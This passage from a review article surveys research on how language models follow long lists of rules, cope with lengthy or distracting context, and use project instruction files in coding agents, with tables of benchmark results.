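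The score is the share of keywords that appear, so it measures per-rule compliance and does not multiply compliance rates across rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at 500 keywords, included 68.9% of them and missed about 155.

| Model | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
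| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 65.6% | 41.8% | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Models such as o3 stay nearly perfect up to a threshold of 150 keywords or more and then drop. GPT-4.1 declines at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fall steeply at first and then level off, which the researchers call exponential decay. Even nearly perfect performance may not be enough for someone who needs every keyword. If failures are independent, a model that includes 98.2% of 100 keywords would include all of them in only about one report in six.

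"Exponential" may be the wrong description for some of these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's percentages convert to about 39 keywords out of 50, 43 out of 100, 42 out of 250 and 43 out of 500. It includes roughly 40 keywords however many the prompt lists, so its compliance rate is about 40 divided by the length of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that the flat part of such curves, at 7% to 15%, may be a lower bound on compliance, but Haiku's rate would probably fall further with a list of 1,000 keywords.

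That kind of limit could come from the length of the report as much as from the number of rules, because a report of typical length has room for only so many unusual words. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. A judge model rated the coherence of its reports below 6 out of 10, the researchers' cutoff for a plausible report. Most other models kept their reports coherent.

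Kutomanov makes a related objection, that the difficulty comes from fitting the words into sensible prose, which gets harder with every added word. Listing 500 words would be trivial, but IFScale rejects bare lists and makes the model try again. IFScale shows a clear fall in $p$, but it therefore can't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of a harder writing task.

Most failures were omissions, where the report left out a keyword entirely. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish these from modifications, where the report used a variant such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With short lists, many models made both errors about equally often. At 500 keywords, GPT-4.1 made about five omissions for every modification, and Llama 4 Scout made about 35. In practice, a reader can easily miss an omission because nothing in the text marks it.

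o4-mini may stop working through the list of keywords once it gets too long. Its average response time rose from 12 seconds at 10 keywords to 436 seconds at 250, where it still included 87% of them. At 500 keywords, it took 29 seconds and included 34%, which is fewer words than it included at 250. This explanation is only a guess, because response times also depend on the provider's servers.

### Eighty rules and almost no perfect responses

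In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested instructions closer to those in a typical system prompt. Five models wrote short essays from prompts containing 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked whether the essays followed every rule.

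| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

These are perfect-response rates. At 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays followed every rule, and at 120 and 160 none did.

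Multiplying a constant per-rule success rate can't by itself produce a drop this steep. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept the per-rule rate implied by its ten-rule result, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures are 24% and zero. The gap is more striking because the average rule gets easier as the list grows. The five structural rules are harder than the word rules, and they make up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest. As in IFScale, though, part of the fall may come from the writing task, since the model has to fit more required words into the same word-count range.

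A model that followed each of 80 rules 94% of the time would produce a perfect essay only about once in 140 attempts, so a score of zero at that length doesn't mean it has stopped following rules. Eliav uses the perfect-response rate as the main measure because the mix of rules changes with list length, which makes average compliance hard to compare, but also fits curves to per-rule compliance. Claude Haiku's curve has its "knee", where compliance falls away, at around 100 rules, so the model was apparently still following most individual rules at a length where none of its essays were perfect.

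Eliav also varied how the rules were presented, which neither earlier experiment did. The same rules appeared as Markdown bullets, plain lines, running prose or a table, in either the system prompt or the user message. No format was consistently best. Per-rule compliance usually differed by a couple of percentage points between Markdown and plain text, in either direction. The clearest exception was Qwen 35B, which did better with plain text at most prompt lengths, including a 4.8-point difference at 160 rules.

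Gemini Flash had a different problem. At 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15.0 points lower with a table. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. A user would immediately notice this fault in how the model delivers its answer.

For most of the models, the placement of the rules mattered at least as much as their format. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user message raised per-rule compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone with a long list of rules could quickly try both positions, but the result would apply only to the model they tested.

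Eliav recommends redesigning any prompt that reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules over several turns or adding a separate checking step. Both remedies seem reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. Repetition has some direct support. In an experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov reviews, joint compliance fell sharply as rules accumulated, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored it to between 90% and 100%. Those prompts had at most five rules, so it's unclear whether repetition would also work with 80.

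### Measuring capacity with meaningless text

Kutomanov uses word-swapping rules, which avoid the interference that can arise when several rules apply to the same piece of writing. The text is a series of short nouns in lines of ten, without punctuation, and a rule might replace every "lake" with "stone". No replacement word appears in the original text or is itself replaced by another rule, so carrying out one rule never changes what another requires. A program computes the correct output, and each place where a rule applies counts as a separate trial. For example, two rules whose target words each occur five times give ten trials. The full measurement of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials.

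The analysis then separates the number of rules from other sources of difficulty, such as the length of the text, the share of words to replace and a rule's place in the list. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability that replacement $i$ in request $j$ is correct. The model has the form

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}}=\sum_u g_u(x_{u,ij})+b_j,$$

where $g_u$ is the contribution of one source of difficulty, $x_{u,ij}$ is its level in that trial, and $b_j$ allows some requests to be harder than others for no measured reason. Kutomanov first estimates each contribution separately over a series of ranges, each twice as wide as the last, and then fits a smooth curve through the estimates. This way the data determine the shape of the decline.

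The instruction capacity is the number of rules $m$ at which the average success rate $\bar\pi$ falls to a chosen level $q$ while everything else stays at its easiest level $x^0$:

$$\bar\pi(m;x^0)=q.$$

For GPT-4o mini at $q=0.95$, the answer is 37 to 38 rules, but it drops to 18 or 19 when the rules cover every word in the text.

This is the cleanest evidence that $p$ falls with the number of rules, because here an extra rule doesn't make the others harder to satisfy. The capacity figure refers to the share of correct replacements, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini can follow 38 rules in one prompt without mistakes. If the rules failed independently and each applied once, all 38 replacements would be correct only about 14% of the time.

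The figure also describes an impossible task. The easiest level for text length is 20 words, but a task with 38 rules needs at least 38 different words to replace. The estimate therefore comes from adding up fitted curves, and nobody could check it by running that task.

A bigger limitation is how artificial the task is. GPT-4o mini reaches 95% with nearly 40 replacement rules, but on IFScale it included only 94% of the words with 10 keywords and 66% with 50. Kutomanov hopes the method will eventually let researchers express the load of an ordinary prompt in replacement rules, but there is no way yet to convert a real rule into them. The method has also been tested on only one model, an old one, so there is no evidence so far that models with a higher capacity do better on real prompts.

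### Position in the list

People often advise putting the most important rules first, and IFScale partly supports this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third. With few rules, the ratio was close to 1. It peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, where models missed late rules much more often than early ones, and fell back towards 1 in longer lists. The researchers conclude that overloaded models fail more uniformly across the list, so ordering it becomes less useful.

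The ratio returns to 1 partly because an error rate can't exceed 100%. When a model misses most of the keywords throughout the list, its error rate for late keywords can't be much higher than its rate for early ones. If it includes 10% of the early keywords and 5% of the late ones, the early keywords are twice as likely to appear, but the error rates are 90% and 95%, so the ratio is only 1.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the fewest errors at 500 keywords, and its ratio rose from 1.67 at 250 keywords to 1.78 at 500. Early rules may well keep an advantage in long lists that this ratio doesn't show.

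In other experiments, the direction of the effect varied by model. Kutomanov reviews a study by Li and colleagues in which models had to include 3 to 20 listed words. GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports better compliance with early rules for Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and with later rules for Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

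The early advantage in that second experiment is hard to interpret. The score for position 1 averages over prompts with 1 to 20 rules, while the score for position 20 comes only from prompts with 20. Late positions would look worse even if order had no effect, because they occur only in long lists. The late advantage for Claude and Gemini is more convincing, because this bias would have reduced it.

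Kutomanov also cites work by Zeng and colleagues, who shuffled the constraints within a prompt and found that several kinds of models did best when the hard constraints came before the easy ones. For a list of ordinary length, this finding may be more useful than a general preference for the top or the bottom, provided the writer knows which rules are hard for the model.

### Conflicts and realistic rules

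The shop owner might ask for a description that is easy to read and also contains the manufacturer's technical terms. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* tested combinations like this, using 21 rules typical of company prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos. One rule asked for a Flesch reading ease between 70 and 80. The Flesch formula penalises long sentences and long words, so technical terms make the target harder to reach. For nearly all seven models, success on this rule was negatively correlated with success on the rule requiring certain keywords. The correlations were modest, at −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral.

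Qwen3 showed a stronger conflict, with a correlation of −0.53 between answering in JSON and placing a special marker at the start of the content. Putting the marker before the JSON makes the output invalid, and the rules don't say to put it inside. Rewording one rule can fix the conflict without shortening the list.

These rules also differ far more in difficulty than IFScale's keywords do. All seven models kept to the requested tone at least 99% of the time. Compliance with the reading-ease rule ranged from 42% to 81%, and compliance with a rule to organise the text into lists with dashes ranged from 7% for a small DeepSeek model to 99% for Llama 3.3. Adding a tone rule is therefore much less likely to cause a failure than adding a reading-ease rule, although each counts as one rule. The tone figure may overstate compliance, because GPT-4o mini judged that rule and a middling score was enough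 to pass.

Compliance dropped for nearly all the models when the prompt had more than 15 of these rules. Between 7 and 15 rules, it went up and down, which the researchers attribute to which rules were in the prompt and how they interacted. So for lists of the length most people write, the content of the rules may matter more than their number.

Two benchmarks that Kutomanov reviews come closer to real use. AgentIF takes its instructions from working agent applications, and they average about 12 constraints each. The best model tested followed all of them in fewer than 30% of cases, which corresponds to following each constraint roughly 90% of the time if failures are independent. AdvancedIF uses dialogues written by experts, with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 with reasoning met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues. Both benchmarks rely on judge models, and AdvancedIF's judge agreed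 only moderately well with the experts' labels.

The newest models in any of these experiments are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the largest models of late 2026 may already be able to follow more rules than these results suggest before compliance drops. Compliance has improved quickly before. When asked to include 100 keywords, GPT-4o included 49% of them, and GPT-4.1, released about a year later, included 95%.

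## Adding text that leaves the task unchanged

Each added rule in the last section gave the model something more to do. The shop owner's returns policy adds no task and contains no facts about the bottle, so if she pastes it above her request and the description gets worse, the cause must be either the policy's length or something in its wording. Researchers have spent several years trying to separate these two causes, and they still disagree about how much harm length does by itself.

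### From one stray sentence to thousands of tokens

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. An invented example is a problem about the price of six pencils that also mentions the shopkeeper's age. Such additions easily distracted the models. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several answers and taking the most common one. A stray number in an arithmetic problem is closer to a distractor than to padding, because it looks like something the solution might need.

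Even a small amount of irrelevant text can do harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 tokens of it before a question and measured how far the model's score for the right answer fell. The fall levelled off at around 50 tokens, so the first couple of sentences seem to cause most of it. Moving the irrelevant text to the middle of the question or after it made no clear difference. However, 300 tokens is only about half a page, and the results don't show what happens at 30,000.

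Work on longer inputs first looked at position. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that accuracy follows a U shape, peaking when the relevant information is at the start or end of the input. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) then padded the same reasoning questions with text of different lengths, types and positions, and found that reasoning got notably worse at lengths far below the models' technical maximum.

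When a model wrongly answers a question padded with extra text, it may have failed to find the relevant sentences, or it may have found them and reasoned badly. Most early work assumed that the model had failed to find them.

### Thirty thousand tokens between the facts and the question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, designed a test to rule out that first cause. They took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence (the facts needed for the answer) and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. These are the easiest positions according to *Lost in the Middle*. They also kept the evidence in one piece so that the model didn't have to gather it from several places.

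In the simplest task, models were given the values of 50 variables and had to find the sum of three. The other tasks came from existing benchmarks: school maths problems from GSM8K (with the solution steps already in the evidence), multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and short Python functions from HumanEval.

To check retrieval, Du and colleagues told the model in a separate run to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as it did without the essays. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

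That is the clearest result in the study. "Perfect retrieval" describes some of the others less well. Mistral 7B, the second model, copied only 68.5% of the padded MMLU problems exactly, and Llama copied 83% of the variable lists. A model that can copy the evidence when told to may also fail to look it up when told only to answer, so the check shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it used it.

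The abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85%. The largest was Llama's on the variable sums, where accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The detailed results also include a loss below this range, 12.3 percentage points for Llama on GSM8K. Mistral lost fewer points on HumanEval than Llama did, but only because it started at 34.8% and fell to zero.

Du and colleagues tested five models, but used essays and copying only with Llama and Mistral, because the three commercial models sometimes refused to recite a long input. The commercial models instead answered questions padded with whitespace, and they mostly held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o still got every variable sum right and lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing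 would have scored higher, so the model was probably not giving answers in the expected form, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

### Moving the evidence and hiding the padding

Even irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test on Llama and Mistral with whitespace between the evidence and the question instead. They also tried putting the whitespace before both, which kept the evidence next to the question. In the last version, they masked the padding so the model couldn't attend to it. The padding still counted in the position numbering, so the evidence stayed just as far from the question.

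The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Masked padding between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
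| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without padding varied by about six points between conditions, so small differences in the table mean little. But every cell is negative, and whitespace between the evidence and the question did less harm than essays in the same place.

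In one of their examples, the problem sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then contradicted itself by writing that it didn't have the value of x2, and gave no answer.

The last two columns are the most informative because each removes a different possible cause of the drop in accuracy. Masked padding can't take attention away from the evidence, but it does increase the distance between the evidence and the question. Whitespace placed before both the evidence and the question leaves that distance unchanged, but the model can attend to it. Accuracy fell in both conditions, so neither lost attention nor extra distance can be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues conclude that length itself hurts performance, whatever the padding contains.

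Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that whitespace and masking are both less neutral than they look. On MMLU, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Thousands of blank tokens are unusual input for a model, which may lower accuracy more than the added length does.

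The objection to masking is stronger. Liu repeated the masked test on MMLU with two other models and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu then tested a simple retrieval task with the padding masked and with the same padding visible, a comparison Du and colleagues lacked. At 32,000 tokens, masking the padding roughly halved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, from 96%–99% to 48%–54%.

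Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which doesn't occur in training. Llama's results in the table fit this, because masking reduced its performance more than visible whitespace did on all four tasks. If masking only removed a distraction, it should have reduced performance less. Mistral's results mostly show the opposite pattern.

So the masked condition doesn't measure how much ordinary length reduces performance. However, Liu's retrieval task is much easier than writing a Python function, and the comparison on MMLU stops at about 4,000 tokens. Liu acknowledges that the effect of 30,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text on reasoning is still unknown.

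Another small result suggests that added length alone does little harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many items and padded each item with repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. The padding raised the average item from 136 tokens to 326, but success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was held constant.

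### How attention spreads over a longer input

The usual explanation for losses on long inputs is attention dilution. When a language model of the usual type (a transformer) produces a token, it scores the tokens before it and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with a larger weight has more influence on what comes next. Suppose that one earlier token matters, that its score is higher by $a$ than the scores of $N$ other tokens, and that those $N$ scores are all equal. The weight on the token that matters is

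$$w=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}.$$

With $a=10$, $e^a$ is about 22,000. The important token's weight is about 0.92 with 2,000 other tokens and 0.18 with 100,000. The token itself hasn't changed, and each of the others gets very little attention, but 100,000 of them together get most of it.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses the same relation to bound the effect of padding. The ratio of the padding's total weight to the informative token's weight is of order $Ne^{-a}$, where $a$ is the difference in score between that token and the highest-scoring piece of padding. In the example, this ratio rises from 0.09 to 4.5.

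The calculation describes a single attention step, but a real model has many layers with several attention heads in each, some of which may specialise in finding particular things. Real scores aren't equal, and the relevant information usually takes up more than one token. The result also depends heavily on $a$. If training had given the important token an advantage of 14 instead of 10, its weight at 100,000 tokens would be back at 0.92. A lower weight also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. In Liu's measurements, the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly changed until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, and then it dropped steeply.

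Another possible explanation is the U-shaped effect of position reported in *Lost in the Middle*. It can't explain the losses Du and colleagues measured, because they put the evidence in the best positions. *The Intrusion Pathway* found no clear effect of position, and neither did an earlier test by the company Chroma, which tried 11 positions for a single fact.

The other explanation is that models see few long examples in training. *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on using language models for document search, notes that positions near the maximum length receive far fewer training updates, even after extra training on long inputs. It offers this only as a possible reason for weaker results on long documents. Du and colleagues also suspect that training has left their models with a position bias. Liu's point about empty positions is a more extreme version of the same idea.

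Dilution cannot explain the losses in the masked condition, because a masked token gets no attention and is not counted in $N$. Something else must have caused those losses, probably the unfamiliar positions. But if masking causes a problem of its own, the masked losses are weak evidence about visible padding, and dilution may well contribute when the padding is visible. One condition in the table is consistent with dilution. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points when whitespace was placed before both the evidence and the question, which kept the distance between them the same but meant the whitespace could take attention.

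### Text that resembles the answer

For everyday prompts, a more relevant consequence of the formula is that a second token with the same score as the important one adds another $e^a$ to the denominator. At $a=10$, that token takes as much attention as 22,000 neutral tokens. By this reckoning, a short data sheet for a different bottle is a bigger concern for the shop owner than a long returns policy.

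In Liu's main experiment, each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest was either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form about other things. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With sentences of the same form in the same positions, it scored between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

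Most of that loss came from lookalike sentences that gave the river a second code, which happened because Liu picked each sentence's subject at random from 51 nouns. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested scored 97% to 100% when there were no such sentences and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Sentences with the same wording but a different subject, such as the mountain, lowered scores very little.

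This makes "competition" a slightly inaccurate name for the effect. If a text gives the river two different codes, no reader can know which one the question refers to, so some of the errors come from ambiguity in the text. At 32,000 tokens, the average input contained about 50 rival codes. The practical advice still holds because real documents do contradict each other, for example when a folder contains both last year's price list and this year's.

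Liu also measured attention on every trial. The attention weight on the evidence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while input length explained at most 8%. These are correlations, because Liu didn't change the attention weights. Where the input contained no rival codes, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the losses, which were small. All the models in the retrieval task had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so they were much smaller than the models most people use.

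In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with distractors that leave the question with a single right answer. In a long text, they hid a sentence saying that the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week. Each distractor changed one detail. In one, the advice came from a college professor, in another it was the worst advice, and in a third it came from a high school classmate.

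Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop in accuracy grew with the length of the surrounding text, and some distractors did more harm than others. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. For the shop owner, a missing answer is an annoyance, but a wrong one might put the other bottle's capacity in a description.

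Hong and colleagues, unlike Liu, found that irrelevant text reduced performance even without distractors, and that it did so more when the question and the hidden sentence had less similar wording. Both findings could follow from the attention formula, though neither study tested this explanation. Liu's question repeats the evidence almost word for word, which presumably gives the evidence a much higher attention score than the padding. A more loosely worded question would give it a smaller advantage, so the same padding would reduce performance more.

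All 18 models were better at finding a sentence about writing advice when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. This is hard to explain, because the sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. The researchers suggest only that structure affects how attention works in long inputs.

They also tested the models on 306 questions about long chat histories, which is closer to normal use. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and trimmed versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. All the models did better on the trimmed versions. Letting them reason before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates.

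This experiment tests more than length, because the full histories contain some near-matches and the model has to find the relevant parts as well as reason about them. Chroma makes search software that picks out relevant text for models to read, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the experiment's size and published code make the findings more credible.

### Refusals in very long inputs

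The first experiment in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* counted broken rules. The second tests much newer models on long inputs. It uses an invented encyclopedia of solar systems, guilds and creatures, which a program generated from templates so that no model could have seen it in training. Eliav cut it to six sizes, from about 2,000 tokens to about 512,000, and presented each size as plain text, Markdown, prose and tables. The added entries look just like the relevant entry, and many share some of its values, but each has a unique name, so they are neither neutral padding nor deliberate traps.

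All five models correctly answered at least 98% of the questions that asked for a fact, such as the name of a system's star, in every format up to the 64,000-token size. The first real drop came at the 128,000-token size, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38% with plain text and 82% to 87% with the other formats. Length can't explain the lower plain-text score, because that version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens. At the 512,000-token size, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% depending on the format, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 93% and 100%.

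Other questions contained a mistake. For example, one gave a star's width as 500 thousand kilometres and asked whether that was right, when the encyclopedia listed 412 thousand. The models hardly ever agreed with the wrong figure, but they more often declined to say whether it was right.

| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
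| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | not tested | not tested |

Eliav describes this as a failure near the limit of each model's context window, but for Claude Haiku it began much earlier. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku could still state nearly any fact when asked for it directly, yet it declined to check 70% of the wrong ones. Du and colleagues similarly found that Llama could copy a problem exactly and then fail to solve it. A test of recall alone would not have detected either failure.

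A third set of questions asked for facts that the encyclopedia doesn't contain, so the correct response was to decline. No model made up a fact in any of the 5,760 responses, but a model that had started to decline every question would also get a perfect score.

The questions at each size came from different entries, so a change from one size to the next could reflect harder questions. Eliav therefore also asked the same 20 questions at every size, and refusals still rose with size. The five models don't include the largest ones of late 2026, which may keep answering at larger sizes.

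### Copying out the evidence first

If a model can find the evidence in a long input but reasons badly while that input is in the prompt, finding and reasoning can be split into separate prompts. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant parts, then gave it only the copied text and the question in a new, short prompt.

On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no essays, it still raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a little of the benefit must come from something other than a shorter input.

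The gains were much smaller for a stronger model on a harder search. GPT-4o answered two sets of questions from RULER, a benchmark where the answer lies in one or more of many documents. Copying first improved its scores by up to 4 points (from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens on the second set). At 128,000 tokens it made no difference on the first set and added 2.2 points on the second.

The method depends on the first step, because anything the model fails to copy is missing from the second prompt. Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for Llama or Mistral because those models missed too much of the evidence and did worse than when answering directly. The trimmed chat histories in *Context Rot* show roughly what a very good first step could achieve, because the researchers identified the relevant parts using existing labels, which they corrected by hand.

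The shop owner could do the same with a long chat by asking the model to list the bottle's specifications and every rule she has given for the description, checking the list, and pasting it into a new conversation. The check is worth a minute because a missing word limit is easy to spot in a short list.

### Facts to find and rules to follow

Hardly any of these experiments measured instruction following. Shi, Levy, Du and their colleagues tested reasoning, and Du's experiments also included some coding. Liu tested recall, except with the exam questions. Hong and colleagues tested recall and how well models answered questions about chat histories. Eliav's second experiment tested recall and how models handled false claims.

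The copying task in *Context Rot* comes closest to testing instruction following. Models had to reproduce exactly a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Every model's accuracy fell as the text got longer. Some repeated the common word until they reached the output limit, and one small Qwen model stopped copying and wrote about needing a rest and maybe going to the beach. But a longer text also requires a longer output, so the task itself grows. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) does measure instruction following in long prompts, but it does so by making models answer questions out of order, which cut accuracy by up to 72%.

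Results about facts may not carry over to rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) makes this point about position effects, because most of the evidence comes from questions with one answer to find, whereas a project rule applies all the time. A question about the river's code contains the word "river", which helps the model find the right sentence, but a request for a product description contains nothing that points to "at most 80 words". If the attention formula applies here, a rule like that has a smaller score advantage than a matching fact, so less padding might be enough to weaken its effect. This guess could be wrong because developers train models specifically to follow instructions.

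Pasted text can also contain rules. Suppose the shop owner adds a marketplace's seller guidelines, which allow descriptions of up to 150 words. The model now has two limits for the same description, hers and the marketplace's. She could fix this by deleting the 150-word line or by adding a sentence saying that her own limit applies, but not by shortening the rest of the guidelines.

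## Giving coding agents a file of project instructions

A coding agent is a language model that can search a project's code, edit its files and run commands until it has finished a task. It usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so developers write a context file containing what they would otherwise have to repeat. The file is typically called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and sits in the project's repository (the folder that holds the code and its history).

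Suppose the shop owner hires a developer to maintain her online shop. His context file might look like this invented one.

> Install packages with `pnpm install`. Run `pnpm test:unit` before you finish. The full test suite takes 25 minutes, so run it only when asked. The database stores prices in cents. The product pages are in `src/catalog`. Do not edit anything in `src/generated`. Do not add a package without asking.

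The first paragraph is mostly commands, the second gives facts about the code, and the third contains prohibitions. Real files have a similar mix. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 context files. About 70% of the files covered implementation details, 68% covered architecture, and 62% gave commands for building and running the software. Fewer than 15% mentioned security.

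Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot load these files automatically when a session starts, so the text is in the context before the developer's first request. Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md file in the main folder, and reads one in a subfolder when it starts working in that subfolder. It reads AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imports it.

Developers hope that a file of project instructions will help an agent complete more tasks by telling it which commands to use and where things are. They also hope it will get the agent to follow conventions that the code doesn't reveal, such as a ban on new packages. Most of the research has measured task completion.

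### Real tasks with and without a file

In February 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published a test of whether context files help agents resolve real software issues. They started with SWE-bench, an established benchmark built from issues in popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so a model generated them.

To test files that developers had written, the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories. Each task came from a change the project had already accepted. A coding agent wrote an issue description and tests, which had to fail on the old code and pass with the accepted change. The researchers then inspected every task and loosened the tests in 25 of them. For example, one test had required a particular error message.

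The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, generated file | CTXBench, developer's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

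On CTXBench, the four models averaged 59.6% with no file, 57.8% with a generated one and 62.0% with the developers' own. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference, and each CTXBench score has a standard error of about four points.

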